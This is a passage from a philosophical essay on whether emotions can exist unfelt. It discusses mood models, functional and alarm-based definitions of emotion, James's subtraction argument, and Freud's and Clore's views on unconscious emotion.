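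If a spider drops onto her pillow and wakes her, all three definitions imply that affect is present. Telling her the spider is harmless may not help, since Russell notes that people can find a spider unpleasant while knowing it cannot hurt them. So her standing fear is more than a belief that spiders are dangerous. But while she sleeps, that fear is only a disposition, like the sleeping man's fear of heights, and not an unfelt emotion.

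Mood is harder to classify. Ryle regards it as a propensity. The psychiatrist Jean Delay, quoted in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* (Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues, 2026), similarly calls it a basic affective disposition that gives each state of mind a pleasant or unpleasant tone. Russell instead treats a mood as something that is happening, namely core affect that lasts and has no definite object. Both descriptions seem partly right, because someone in a gloomy mood feels gloomy and is also disposed to take the next piece of news badly.

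### Mood as momentum

In *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) propose that mood represents whether things have recently been going better or worse than expected, and that it affects how people perceive later events. For example, an animal that learns the value of each fruit tree separately will be slow to discover that rain has made every tree more fruitful. If a few pleasant surprises put it in a good mood, and the mood makes the next fruit seem even better, its expectations will rise faster. A bad mood can likewise help it lower its expectations faster when winter is coming.

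Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, had already built a mathematical model of this process. Suppose an agent expects a reward $v$ and receives a reward $r$ while in a mood $m$, which lies between −1 and 1. The reward it perceives, $r'$, and its surprise, $\delta$, are:

$$r' = r \times f^{\,m} \qquad\qquad \delta = r' - v$$

The number $f$ controls how mood affects perceived reward, and *Navigating Uncertainty* uses the same formula in a later model of decision-making. If $f$ is 1, mood makes no difference. If it is above 1, rewards seem larger in a good mood and smaller in a bad one, and if it is between 0 and 1, the effect is reversed. After each reward, the agent updates its expectation and a running average of its surprises, $h$, which determines its mood:

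$$v \leftarrow v + \eta_v\,\delta \qquad\qquad h \leftarrow h + \eta_h(\delta - h) \qquad\qquad m = \tanh(h)$$

The two $\eta$ terms are learning rates, and the function tanh keeps mood between −1 and 1.

Suppose an animal in a neutral mood expects 8 pieces of fruit from a tree that always gives 10. Let both learning rates be 0.1 and $f$ be 1.2. On the first visit, mood has no effect, so the surprise is 2. The expectation rises by a tenth of this, to 8.2, and the mood rises to about 0.2. On the second visit, the same 10 pieces seem like $10 \times 1.2^{0.2}$, or about 10.37, so the surprise is 2.17.

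| Visit | Mood on arrival | Perceived reward | Surprise | New expectation | Surprise if mood had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 10.00 | 2.00 | 8.20 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 10.37 | 2.17 | 8.42 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 10.71 | 2.30 | 8.65 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 11.01 | 2.36 | 8.88 | 1.46 |

The tree gives 10 pieces every time, yet the surprise grows over these visits. After the tenth visit the animal expects 10.14 pieces, more than the tree ever gives. Its expectation then keeps rising towards the inflated reward, the surprises shrink, and its mood eventually declines. Once the good mood has faded, 10 pieces disappoint the animal, and a bad mood begins.

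Eldar and Niv simulated 500 encounters with a reward of 10, using the same learning rates and the same $f$, and found that mood and expectation kept swinging up and down. Provided there is some surprise to start the process, their analysis guarantees such swings when

$$f > e^{\frac{1}{r}\left(1 + \frac{\eta_v}{\eta_h}\right)}$$

With these settings the threshold is about 1.22, though the swings already appeared at 1.2. Eldar and Niv suggest that a similar process might contribute to bipolar disorder, although real mood cycles usually take months. The model also separates mood from trait. Mood, $m$, changes with every reward, while the trait, $f$, stays the same. *Parameters as Trait Indicators* treats $f$ as a measure of how stable a person's moods are.

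To test the model, Eldar and Niv had 56 people learn which slot machines paid best. The participants then won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune and played new machines. Winners reported feeling a little better, and losers felt worse. In a final round, participants chose between old and new machines that paid equally often. Among people prone to unstable moods, winners preferred the machines they had played after the wheel spin, and losers preferred the earlier ones. People with stable moods showed no bias. The result was only borderline significant in each of the two groups tested (30 and 26 people), but in the second group brain responses to reward showed the same pattern.

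Later studies found that recent events affect reported mood, but they differ on how. Carrillo and colleagues tested 163 healthy volunteers twice, two weeks apart. In the model that best fitted their mood ratings, mood depended on the results people got, not on their expectations. The model also allowed mood to bias how good a result seemed, but the average effect was indistinguishable from zero. That is compatible with Eldar and Niv's finding that only some people have the bias. However, estimates of each person's bias did not correlate reliably between sessions, so it is hard to say who has it.

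Other results conflict more directly. In *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, surprises affected happiness more than expectations did, and a model that weighted recent events most heavily fitted the ratings well. But according to *The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood*, early events matter most, which an ordinary running average would not predict. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* reports a task in which happiness followed what people needed to learn, not how much they won. Some theorists have already changed the formula. *How mood tunes prediction*, for example, links mood to momentum in reducing prediction errors of every kind, not just errors about reward.

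Even if the formula were correct, $m$ might not be a mood. The 0.53 in the table is not one, since it only describes an imaginary animal. A better candidate would be a state in a real agent that rises and falls with $m$ and changes what the agent learns from its rewards. Like a mood, this state would be positive or negative, would not be about any particular thing, and would affect how the agent responded to whatever came next.

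It would also lack much of what moods involve. Its single dimension could not capture the difference between serenity and elation, or between anxiety and depression. It would change the value of rewards, but according to Russell, a person's mood also affects which memories come to mind, how critically the person thinks and how difficult a task they choose. Its time scale is uncertain because $m$ can jump after a single large surprise, which Eldar and Niv acknowledge is more typical of an emotion.

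The mood that the model inferred for each participant also correlated only weakly with how that person said they felt, at 0.31 on average. Eldar and Niv add that surprises might change mood and the perception of rewards separately. If so, the state that changes how good a reward seems would not be the mood that people report. For now, $m$ is best regarded as a model of one thing that moods may do.

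If such a state exists, it also causes trouble for the definition of affect as desire-like. Eldar and colleagues describe mood as representing how rewards in the environment are changing, which is belief-like, but the state also changes what the agent pursues, which is more like a desire. Russell likewise calls core affect an assessment of one's current condition and gives it a part in motivation. If moods work this way, they fit badly with a definition that requires affect to steer behaviour rather than record how things are.

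## Emotion defined by what it does

The older functional accounts define emotion by its effects on thought and action, so an agent could meet the definition whether or not it felt anything. They start from cases like sudden fright, which takes over what an agent is doing at that moment, unlike a bad mood, which affects how the agent responds to whatever it meets next.

### Emotion as interruption

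In the 1940s several psychologists described emotions as a kind of motive. According to the philosopher Scarantino in *Motivational Theories of Emotions in Philosophy and Affective Science*, Elizabeth Duffy complained in 1948 that she could find nothing in such descriptions to distinguish emotions from other motives. Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence research, later suggested a way to distinguish them in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967). He was replying to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had objected that human thinking, unlike the computer programs that simulated it, is bound up with feelings and serves many motives at once.

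Simon assumed that the brain can attend to only a few things at a time and so has to pursue most of its goals in turn. Someone who gets hungry while writing a letter can finish the letter and then eat. A person stops pursuing a goal after reaching it, getting a good enough result, or running out of time or methods, so no goal keeps control forever. Simon used "motivation" for whatever controls attention at a given time. An agent that works through a queue of goals like this has many motives, but Simon saw no need to attribute emotion to it.

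A queue is safe only if meeting all the agent's needs takes a small part of its time and each need registers early enough. Hunger, for example, has to begin well before starvation to leave time to find food. A charging predator gives no such warning, so Simon argued that an organism also needs an interrupt system. This system must keep checking for urgent conditions during the main activity, and must be able to stop that activity, either permanently or until the emergency is over.

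He listed three sources of interruption: outside events such as a loud noise, urgent bodily needs, and associations in memory, as when a stray thought brings on anxiety. A bodily need interrupts when its drive passes a threshold, and the drive rises faster for things the body stores in smaller amounts.

Sudden, intense stimuli also make the heart race, and people tend to call this bodily arousal the emotion. Simon thought the interruption in the brain caused the arousal, rather than the reverse. He cited evidence that animals still show normal emotional behaviour after experimenters destroy most of the connections between the brain and the nerves that control the heart and glands. He mentioned that people report feelings in these situations but gave the feelings no role in his theory.

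One of Simon's own examples shows that interruption is not enough for emotion. EPAM, a program that simulated how people memorise nonsense syllables, would stop learning one syllable and switch to the next when it appeared, but nobody would call the program emotional. Emotion also seems possible without interruption, since the quiet satisfaction of having solved a puzzle need not interrupt anything. Simon could accept both points, because he claimed only a "close connection" between interruption and much of what people call emotional behaviour.

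### Alarms

Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz turned the idea into a definition. They suppose that an organism has a part whose biological function is to detect abnormal conditions and respond to them, which they compare to an alarm. The organism is in an emotional state if the alarm has detected something and is interrupting, preventing or otherwise disturbing processes that would have gone on without it. The organism is also in an emotional state if the alarm has detected something and is disposed to disturb such processes, but something else, such as a mechanism that protects attention, is holding it in check.

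Suppose a surgeon hears during an operation that her son has been in an accident. She finishes with steady hands, though the news would take over her thoughts if her concentration slipped. Under the clause about held-back alarms, she is in an emotional state the whole time, whether or not she feels anything while she operates. Her state differs from a standing fear of dogs when no dog is near, because her alarm has already gone off.

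Under the same definition, the driver in the river bed was in an emotional state from the moment he braked, because something in him detected the crocodile and stopped him from driving on.

Sloman and his colleagues sort emotions by the layer of the mind that the alarm involves:

- *Primary emotions* involve the reactive layer, which responds to what is happening now. An example is being startled by a bang.
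- *Secondary emotions* involve the deliberative layer, which can represent things that have not happened. A man halfway across a rope bridge thinks about what would happen if the rope snapped, and he cannot take another step.
- *Tertiary emotions* involve a layer that monitors and directs the person's own thinking. A woman tries to read a report, but her thoughts keep going back to a humiliating remark from the day before, and she partly loses control of her attention.

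These layers resemble the three levels in the model of Ortony and colleagues.

Scheutz (2002), in *Agents with or without Emotions?*, gives guilt and infatuation as further examples of tertiary emotions and argues that no designer would have to build them in. He compares them to a computer freezing, though nobody programmed it to, when each of its programs is waiting for something that another program holds. He concludes that a robot with human-like powers of reflection would also be capable of these emotions, and that there could never be a robot like Commander Data in *Star Trek*, who reasons as well as any human but has no emotions. This conclusion seems too quick, because although people who reflect are prone to lose control of their thoughts, a machine with the same ability to reflect might have better control of its attention.

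Later writers call the loss of control "perturbance". *Mental Perturbance* (2020) applies the term to repetitive thought as well as to emotion. A separate name is useful because a tune stuck in someone's head also resists control, and few people would call that an emotion.

### An emotion state in any animal

A rat cannot say that it is afraid, and nobody knows how its thinking divides into layers. The neuroscientists David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs therefore looked for properties of emotion that researchers could test for in any animal's behaviour. The table applies their list to a frightened animal and to the fear variable in Arkin's mantis robot.

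| Property | Frightened animal | Mantis robot |
|---|---|---|
| Scalability | The state has degrees, and a closer predator has a stronger effect | No, the variable has only one value above zero |
| Valence | The animal treats the situation as bad | Arguably, since the robot avoids predators |
| Persistence | The state outlasts the predator | No |
| Generalisation | Many things can cause the state, and it alters reactions to unrelated things | Hardly, since only green objects cause it |
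| Global coordination | Heart, posture, attention and behaviour change together | Only the choice of behaviour changes |
| Automaticity | The state takes hold without a decision and is hard to override | Yes |
| Social communication | Other animals can pick up the state from cries or posture | No |

Anderson and Adolphs offer these properties as evidence of an emotion state, and an emotion need not have all of them. On this evidence the robot's variable is a poor candidate for an emotion state, although it works like an alarm. Persistence and generalisation matter most here because they distinguish a lasting internal state from a reflex.

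In *A Science of Emotion without Feelings*, Adolphs describes emotions as controlling behaviour at a level between reflexes and deliberate action. He treats each emotion as a package of changes that occur together because they help an animal cope with a particular kind of challenge. *Disgust as a primary emotional system and its clinical relevance* reports that he calls emotions "functional biological states" and distinguishes them from the experience of emotion, emotion concepts and words, the behaviour emotions cause, and the emotions people attribute to others. Some functional definitions include experience. *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates* defines emotions as passing central states that produce coordinated changes in subjective experience, cognition, behaviour and physiology.

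To defend leaving feelings out, Adolphs imagines intelligent aliens, or perhaps AIs, that have no conscious experiences and no concept of them. They come to Earth and try to explain the brains and behaviour of animals, including humans. His intuition is that they could do this well without mentioning feelings, but would have to invent the concept of emotion. Without it, they would struggle to explain why one encounter with a predator changes an animal's heart rate, attention, memory and choices together.

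The story is good evidence that a concept of emotion can help explain behaviour without referring to feeling, but weaker evidence that the visitors' concept would be the same as ours. A feeling theorist could reply that the visitors had discovered the usual causes and effects of emotion but had missed the emotion itself, much as a scientist born deaf could learn all about sound waves without knowing what a violin sounds like.

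Human talk about feelings would also puzzle the visitors. To explain why people say "I feel frightened", they would probably have to suppose that humans can monitor their own emotions internally. They could then explain some of what we explain with our concept of feeling, though they might not guess that there was anything it was like to be in such a state.

Adolphs also compares emotion with memory, which researchers study in animals, and even in slices of brain, without worrying about consciousness, although people are often conscious of what they remember. He asks why emotion should be different. One possible difference, he grants, is that people are usually conscious of an emotion if it is at all intense. He suggests that emotions coordinate so many systems that they may have to broadcast their effects widely in the brain, and that this broadcasting may accompany or even constitute conscious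 experience. But he thinks scientists need to know what emotions are before they can study how people experience them.

### Readiness to act

In his 1986 theory, the psychologist Nico Frijda defined an emotion as a state of readiness to change one's relation to something. Fear is readiness to get out of something's reach, anger is readiness to remove an obstruction, and disgust is readiness to get rid of an object. Different movements can serve the same aim, so a frightened person may run, freeze, shut a door or make a phone call.

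People are ready to do many things that have nothing to do with emotion, such as ordering spicy food in Thai restaurants, an example Scarantino takes from his own habits. For Frijda, readiness is emotional when it has "control precedence", meaning that it interrupts other activities, prepares the body and mind, keeps the person looking for a chance to act, and persists despite obstacles. The interruption Simon described is only one of these features.

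Scarantino's *The Motivational Theory of Emotions* develops Frijda's idea and illustrates it with two men who visit a circus after hours and discover that a tiger has escaped. Regular Matt works in a bank. Twin Matt is a soldier trained not to become afraid in dangerous situations. Both believe the tiger is dangerous, want to avoid danger, and run away. Only Regular Matt runs because he is afraid, so his fear cannot consist of the beliefs and desires the two men share. He also has a tendency to flee that has taken priority over everything else. It makes him hurry, limits the information he takes in, and prepares his body. He would have trouble standing still even if he believed that was the safest thing to do.

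Under the alarm definition, whether Twin Matt is in an emotional state depends on what his training did. If it removed the alarm, he is unemotional, as Scarantino supposes, but if it only taught him to control the alarm, he is in an emotional state, like the surgeon. An observer at the circus might be unable to tell which effect the training had.

Scarantino defines an emotion as a control system that gives priority to one goal and has the function of achieving that goal in a certain kind of situation. The goal of fear is safety when one is in danger, and the goal of guilt is to make amends when one has done wrong. He uses "function" to mean that the system exists because achieving that goal in that situation was useful in the past, so natural or cultural selection preserved it. Fear therefore registers a danger, as a belief would, and directs the person to avoid it, as a desire would.

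The emotion sets only the general goal, and the person uses ordinary reasoning to decide what to do about it. Someone whose boss insults him at a meeting may slap the boss, or he may decide that his career matters more than getting even, and the urge to retaliate fades. He may also plan to write a letter of complaint in the morning. Scarantino would call the letter an emotional action if the urge still influenced him when he wrote it. By contrast, a nervous speaker who takes a pill to prevent stage fright is acting on a prediction that she will be afraid, not out of fear.

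Frijda and Scarantino disagree about reflexes. Frijda excluded them because he thought that readiness exists only where something can hold the action back. Scarantino counts a reflex as emotional if it has the same goal as one of these prioritised tendencies. Recoiling from an object that suddenly looms up therefore counts, because it has the same goal as fleeing from a tiger, but a knee jerk does not.

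Scarantino also rejects the view that emotions move people only by being pleasant or unpleasant. The philosopher Jesse Prinz thinks that fear contains a signal meaning roughly "less of this", where "this" is the fear itself. He thinks hunger has a similar signal but also a command to eat, so hunger impels action directly, whereas fear only gives a reason for it. Scarantino objects that someone who only wanted less fear could swallow a calming pill while a tiger approached, but frightened people try to get away from the tiger. This is a strong objection to Prinz's way of separating emotion from motivation, because fear, like hunger, has a goal in the world.

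In Scarantino's theory, people having an emotion can feel that a tendency to act has taken priority, but he does not think they have to feel it. His possible examples of emotion without feeling are certain unconscious tendencies in humans and prioritised tendencies in sea slugs, which may have no experiences at all. In his later survey, he suggests that feelings may still make emotional behaviour more vigorous and flexible.

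Joy and sadness are harder for this theory to explain than fear. The psychologist Paul Ekman doubted that joy at a beautiful sunset prepares people to do any one thing. Scarantino answers that joy has the very general goal of engaging with the world, and sadness the goal of not engaging with it. Agnes Moors, another psychologist, objects that an action tendency defined broadly enough to fit every case no longer predicts what the person will do. She makes the same point about anger, which leads some people to attack a colleague and others to avoid him. A "tendency to relate negatively" to an obstacle would cover both, but it would also cover most of what people do about obstacles. Her objection is strongest against the account of joy, where the goal excludes almost nothing. It is weak against the account of fear, because few ways of treating a tiger would count as seeking safety from it.

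### Hunger, surprise and a watchdog

For Simon, mild hunger can wait and is ordinary motivation, whereas intense hunger sets off the interrupt system. Sloman and colleagues reach much the same conclusion. On their account, hunger is not an emotion when it leads a woman to plan her lunch, but it is one when it keeps interrupting her thoughts during a meeting. Concern about rain may likewise lead someone to pack an umbrella without any emotion, which makes the distinction less strange than it sounds. The clause about alarms held in check is harder to accept, because it implies that the woman is in an emotional state even while she manages to concentrate, if her hunger is ready to interrupt but is not yet disrupting anything.

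Anderson and Adolphs's list does not clearly exclude hunger either, since hunger comes in degrees, can be unpleasant, persists and affects the whole animal. Scarantino admits that his theory has the same difficulty, because hunger registers that food supplies are low, directs the animal to eat, and gains priority as it grows.

He gives two possible replies. One follows the psychologist Dalbir Bindra, who argued in 1969 that hunger and fear work in the same way and that separating motivation from emotion is a mistake. Some authors already write as if they accept this, and the paper on disgust uses hunger as an example of an emotional state. The other reply is to add a condition, such as that emotions do not come in regular cycles or do not depend on a system that keeps the body in balance. The second condition is better because it explains why thirst and hunger belong together. But panic at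 being unable to breathe also begins with a disturbance of the body's balance, and most people would call it fear.

The psychologist Ira Roseman separates hunger from fear by how suddenly things change. A person looking for food can search flexibly and with some thought. If a lion appears, the person's prospects suddenly get much worse, and fear replaces the search with a quick, well-tried response such as fleeing or freezing. This fits the contrast between a queue and an interruption, though Roseman accepts that it makes the boundary between motivation and emotion a matter of degree.

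The accounts divide differently over surprise. A man comes downstairs, sees a chair facing the wrong way, and stops to stare at it without finding it good or bad. On the alarm definition this is an emotion, because something abnormal has interrupted him. Ortony and colleagues exclude such surprise because it has no valence. It fits Anderson and Adolphs's list poorly for the same reason, and because it probably does not last. Whether it is an emotion on Scarantino's theory depends on whether finding out what has happened counts as the right sort of goal. These theorists could agree on everything that happens in the man and still disagree about whether to call it an emotion, so further observation would not settle the question.

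Many computers have a watchdog, a separate timer or program that checks whether the main program is responding. If the program hangs, the watchdog stops it and restarts the machine. A more elaborate watchdog might detect that memory was running low and wait for a backup to finish before stepping in. It would detect abnormal conditions, interrupt the main program, and sometimes be disposed to interrupt while something else held it in check. This matches the alarm definition, except that a computer is not an organism and the watchdog's function is not biological.

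The restriction to organisms has some merit, since an animal's alarms serve the animal's own needs, whereas the watchdog serves the people who use the computer. But an appeal to the history of selection would not support the same restriction. Scarantino allows for functions that come from cultural selection, and programmers presumably keep using watchdogs because earlier ones prevented failures. The restriction also fits badly with Scheutz's own view that we should define emotions relative to a kind of architecture, meaning the way a system's parts and processes fit together. If an engineer copied the whole alarm system of a mouse into a machine, Scheutz would need a reason to say that the mouse had emotions and the machine did not, and their different origins do not seem to be enough.

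A better reason for excluding the watchdog is that it does so little. It does not change what the computer attends to or learns, and its state does not affect how the computer handles anything else afterwards. This reason is principled, but it would not exclude a machine that did all of those things.

### The charge of admitting too much

These cases support a general objection that functional definitions include states that are plainly not emotions. Adding conditions can exclude those states. Requiring valence excludes the man's surprise, requiring persistence excludes the watchdog, and requiring an outside cause excludes hunger. But each added condition may also exclude genuine emotions, such as a brief fright or the panic of suffocation. A critic may suspect that theorists are choosing conditions to match a list of emotions they had already drawn up another way, perhaps by how those emotions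 feel.

Scheutz replies that emotion is a cluster concept, meaning that we can say what is typical of emotions but cannot give a set of conditions that all emotions and only emotions meet. Social scientists concentrate on embarrassment and pride, brain scientists on reactions that people share with other animals, and each group's definition suits its own examples. On this view, a borderline case such as hunger does not refute a definition, because theorists sharpen the concept for a purpose and the test is whether the result serves that purpose. Grouping fear with ravenous hunger and surprise makes sense for explaining why people lose their train of thought, but not for finding out what a patient is suffering from.

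Scarantino similarly says that whether hunger counts as an emotion depends on how far a mature theory has to respect ordinary intuitions. He expects science to revise the everyday categories anyway. For example, he thinks it may be best to split disgust into separate emotions, because disgust at rotten meat makes people spit it out, while disgust at racism makes them shun the racist.

The reply works against anyone who demands a definition without borderline cases, since few concepts in psychology have one. But it does not make all definitions equally good. Anyone who makes the definition of "emotion" more precise in a way that includes watchdogs should explain what we learn by grouping them with frightened mice, which may be very little.

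Scheutz complains that AI researchers call a state of a program "sadness" without explaining what it has in common with human sadness. The program may do no more than move from a state labelled "disappointment" to one labelled "sadness". Human disappointment also depends on processes that determine what the person would have done if things had gone slightly differently, and two labelled states with a transition between them don't include those processes.

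He also distinguishes having emotions, having feelings and being aware of either, and holds that each requires more mechanisms than the one before. In his view, an agent has emotions if its architecture supports the right processes, such as appraisal. To have feelings, it must also represent enough of itself and monitor those representations. He therefore defines both emotion and feeling by function, and a feeling theorist will doubt both definitions for the same reason, because an agent could apparently monitor its own states in great detail without there being anything it is like to be that agent.

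## The argument that an unfelt emotion is no emotion

A feeling theorist who thinks that functional definitions miss the emotion itself has to argue that feeling is essential to emotion. The usual argument has two premises:

1. Every emotion is a feeling, or has a feeling as an essential part.
2. A feeling is a conscious experience, so nobody can have one without experiencing it.

If both premises are true, nobody can have an emotion without experiencing it, and an unfelt state that functions like fear is not fear. Most of the dispute concerns the first premise, for which William James gave the best-known argument. A few philosophers also deny the second, although it looks true by definition.

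### James takes the feelings away

James, in *What is an Emotion?* (1884), asks readers to imagine a strong emotion and then take away every feeling of its bodily symptoms. He cannot imagine what would remain of fear without the feelings of a racing heart, shallow breath, trembling lips, weak limbs and gooseflesh. Grief without its sobs and its pang in the chest would be only the knowledge that something deplorable had happened. A calm judgment that somebody deserved punishment would take the place of rage. James concludes that each of these emotions is the feeling of the bodily changes that a sight or a thought sets off.

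He limits this "subtraction argument" to emotions with a distinct bodily expression, such as fear, anger and rapture. He treats the pleasure of solving a problem separately, and says that without some bodily thrill it is closer to a judgement than to an emotion. He also limits the argument to human beings, for whom he says an emotion without bodily feeling is inconceivable, and allows that a pure spirit might have one.

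James must also assume that people feel every bodily change "acutely or obscurely" the moment it happens. Otherwise someone could have all the bodily changes of fear and feel none of them. He points out that a person with a slight worry can usually find a tension around the eyes and brows, and that an embarrassed person can find something in the throat. But these examples show only that people can feel many changes when they look for them. James himself cites experiments in which almost any sensation made the arteries of the arm narrow and widen, and few people would claim to feel that.

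A case from 1967 is even harder for James to explain. A novice parachutist, about to make his first jump, was surprised to feel so calm, but then he glanced down and saw that his knees were shaking. Díaz, in *Against emotions as feelings* (2023), retells this story as possible evidence of unconscious emotion. James would have to say that the man had felt his knees shaking all along, but so obscurely that he didn't notice until he looked down.

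### What the subtraction shows

James starts from a person's *consciousness* of an emotion, so his argument can show only what that consciousness contains. If someone hearing a party through a wall subtracted every sound from the experience, nothing of the party would be left in it, but the party does not consist of sounds. If fear also has unconscious parts, they were never in the experience from which James subtracts.

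Whiting describes another introspective argument with the same weakness. When you are anxious, you can attend to the anxiety and then to how it feels. If your attention does not move, this suggests that the anxiety and its feeling are the same thing. But attention can only settle on something conscious, so it would not move even if the anxiety also had an unconscious part.

According to Pineda (2012), the philosopher Jesse Prinz accepts the subtraction argument and agrees with James that emotions are perceptions of bodily changes. But Prinz thinks these perceptions can be unconscious, as many psychologists think seeing can be. On his view, an emotion is a feeling when it is conscious, but it can also occur unfelt. James cannot use the subtraction argument to answer Prinz, because if fear disappears when we take away every perception of the body, that may be because fear requires the perception,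 whether or not it is conscious.

James also subtracts too much. When he imagines rage without its feelings, he takes away the "impulse to vigorous action" as well, and gives the man limp muscles, calm breathing and a placid face. Such a man is plainly not in a rage, but he differs from an angry man in two respects:

| | Feels anger | Does not feel anger |
|---|---|---|
| Ready to retaliate | Ordinary anger | The disputed case |
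| Not ready to retaliate | Heat and tension that lead nowhere | James's calm verdict |

James compares ordinary anger with the calm verdict, which lacks the readiness to act, the pounding heart and the narrowed attention as well as the feeling. To show that feeling is essential, he would have to remove only the feeling and keep the rest. It is much less obvious that the result would not be anger.

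We can also keep the feeling and subtract the inclinations that usually come with it. A woman reads an insulting letter, and her face burns and her chest tightens. But she has no inclination to answer it, complain about it or think badly of the person who wrote it, and she would have none if he walked into the room. James's theory implies that she is angry, as long as her bodily feelings are those of anger. Frijda would say that she is not, because he defines anger as readiness to remove an obstruction.

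Her case is hard to imagine, partly because the feeling of anger seems to include the feeling of an urge. This is a problem for James, because if the difficulty of imagining anger without feeling proved that feeling was essential, the difficulty of imagining anger without any urge would prove that readiness to act was essential too. A more modest conclusion that fits both thought experiments is that typical anger includes both feeling and readiness to act. Neither experiment settles whether a state that lacks one of them is still anger.

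In a postscript, James discusses a real case close to the disputed one. A 15-year-old shoemaker's apprentice had lost all sensation inside and outside his body, except in one eye and one ear. If emotions are feelings of bodily changes, the boy should have had none. Yet his doctor reported that he showed shame when he soiled his bed and grief when he could not taste a favourite dish. The doctor also told James in a letter that the boy quarrelled with the hospital attendants and seemed afraid of punishment.

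James replied that nobody had asked the boy what he felt. The boy ate without feeling hungry, though a stranger would have assumed he was hungry, and he might likewise have acted angry without feeling anger. James admitted that his theory would fail if such a patient recognised the same feelings he had had before the illness. This is a fair test of whether emotional *feelings* come from the body. It does not help to show that emotions must be feelings, because James defends his theory by suggesting that the boy might quarrel and sulk without feeling anger, and his opponents would call that unfelt anger.

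The argument also depends on readers agreeing with James about what is left after the subtraction. He says most people do, and many of the rest have not understood the question. Díaz reports a study that asked participants about the subtraction, and most thought their emotions would persist without bodily feelings. Their answers were nearly the same whether they imagined an emotion or the experimenters had induced one, and did not depend on how reflective they were or how well they sensed their own bodies.

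These answers count against James more than against the feeling theory in general. Someone who imagines grief without a lump in the throat may still be imagining a painful awareness of loss, which is also a feeling. In *Towards a New Feeling Theory of Emotion* (2011), Kriegel gives the example of his grief for his grandfather when he was an adolescent. He experienced a person as lost, and this sense of loss was part of how the grief felt, not a cold thought accompanied by bodily sensations. Indignation likewise includes a felt nudge to put the wrong right. Kriegel therefore divides James's theory into two claims. The first is that an emotion is what it is because of how it feels, and the second is that how it feels is entirely a matter of bodily sensation. Most later philosophers rejected the first claim and kept the second, but Kriegel thinks they should have kept the first and rejected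 the second.

His richer account of feeling makes the subtraction argument more plausible, because very little grief seems to be left if we take away the felt loss, the felt longing and the bodily pang together. But the argument still starts from conscious grief, so it cannot rule out grief that is not conscious. The survey evidence now counts more directly against the feeling theory, since Díaz cites further studies in which most people accepted that there could be emotions, and even pains, that nobody feels. Such surveys show how people use words and cannot settle what emotions are, but they make it harder to defend the feeling theory as common sense.

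### Freud and Clore on unconscious causes

Freud agreed with the feeling theory on this point, writing in "The Unconscious" (1915) that it is "of the essence of an emotion that we should feel it" (in the translation that Whiting quotes). He knew this sounded odd from a psychoanalyst, because analysts often speak of unconscious love, hate and anger. He explained this usage by what happens to an emotion when a person represses an idea (keeps it out of consciousness).

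LacanOnline's *Reading 'The Unconscious'* (2010), a commentary on the essay, sets out three possibilities. Sometimes the emotion remains conscious but loses its connection with the idea behind it, as when someone is furious about a trivial event at work and does not know the real source of the fury. Sometimes the emotion turns into anxiety, which the person feels instead. And sometimes repression stops the emotion from developing at all.

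Freud thought it legitimate to speak of an "unconscious affect" when repression has stopped an emotion, but he held that only a "potential beginning" of the emotion, prevented from developing, exists in the unconscious. A repressed idea goes on existing there because it is based on memory traces. An emotion, in his view, is instead a process of discharge, and people perceive its last stages as feelings. Natsoulas (1991), in *Freud and consciousness*, also reads Freud as holding that emotions occur only in the part of the mind responsible for perception and consciousness.

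This account explains why an analyst could find it useful to talk of unconscious anger even if all anger were felt. It gives no independent reason to believe that all anger is felt, since Freud states that principle and then fits the clinical cases to it. The cases do not always fit easily. Anna O., a patient of Freud's colleague Josef Breuer, was nursing her sick father when she heard dance music and wished she could join the party. After that, rhythmic music made her cough throughout her illness. If an emotion connected with that wish was producing the cough, the emotion had developed beyond a potential beginning. Freud could reply that the repressed idea produced the cough without any emotion, but the case does not show which happened.

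The psychologist Gerald Clore argued in 1994 that emotions are never unconscious, although their causes may be. *The Case for Unfelt Feelings* (Tullmann, 2020) reports his claim that affective experiences must be experienced. But Clore also believes that the unconscious aspects of emotion make us in many ways "strangers to ourselves", according to *Cognition Colored by Emotion*, a report of a lecture he gave to the Association for Psychological Science.

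Many supposed examples of unconscious emotion are conscious emotions with unconscious causes. A woman may be irritable all morning because of a remark she has forgotten. She is conscious of her irritation, but not of the remark or her appraisal of it as an insult. According to Barrett, Niedenthal and Winkielman's *Introduction* to a book on emotion and consciousness, James similarly held that an emotion is a conscious perception of bodily changes, which can have unconscious origins.

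The distinction still leaves cases in which the person denies being irritated at all. In those cases, Clore's argument has to rely on the claim that an affective experience must be experienced. That claim is true, but it does not establish that every emotion is an affective experience. Tullmann cites Berridge and Winkielman's complaint that many theorists simply stipulate that feelings are conscious. The stipulation is harmless if "feeling" is defined as conscious experience. It becomes a problem when a theorist also assumes that "emotion" and "feeling" name the same thing, because the theorist can then conclude that emotions must be felt without offering any evidence about emotions.

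Tullmann disputes the second premise instead. She accepts that emotions consist at least partly of feelings, but denies that feelings have to be conscious. By a feeling she means the quality that distinguishes anger from joy, as redness distinguishes the look of an apple from that of a lime. She builds on the philosopher David Rosenthal, who thinks a mental state can have such a quality without being conscious. She also distrusts introspection, and thinks behaviour and expression are often better evidence of what someone feels than the person's own report.

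Her view is coherent if the quality is something other than what the experience is like. But then her unfelt feelings are not experiences, and most feeling theorists would say that she no longer holds their theory, even though she still uses the word "feeling". It is clearer to use "feeling" for conscious experience and ask whether an emotion can occur without it.

### A man who says he is not angry

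Suppose that a manager gives Helen a project that Martin had hoped to lead. Martin congratulates her and means it. Two days later he has slammed two doors, snapped at Helen when she asked for a file, and rejected a proposal of hers that he would have accepted a week earlier. His jaw is tight and his pulse is fast. When a friend asks whether he is angry with Helen, Martin thinks about it and sincerely answers that he isn't, he is just busy.

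Most people would say that Martin is angry and does not know it. If they are right, and he really feels no anger, then James, Freud and Clore are wrong, so feeling theorists have to describe him differently.

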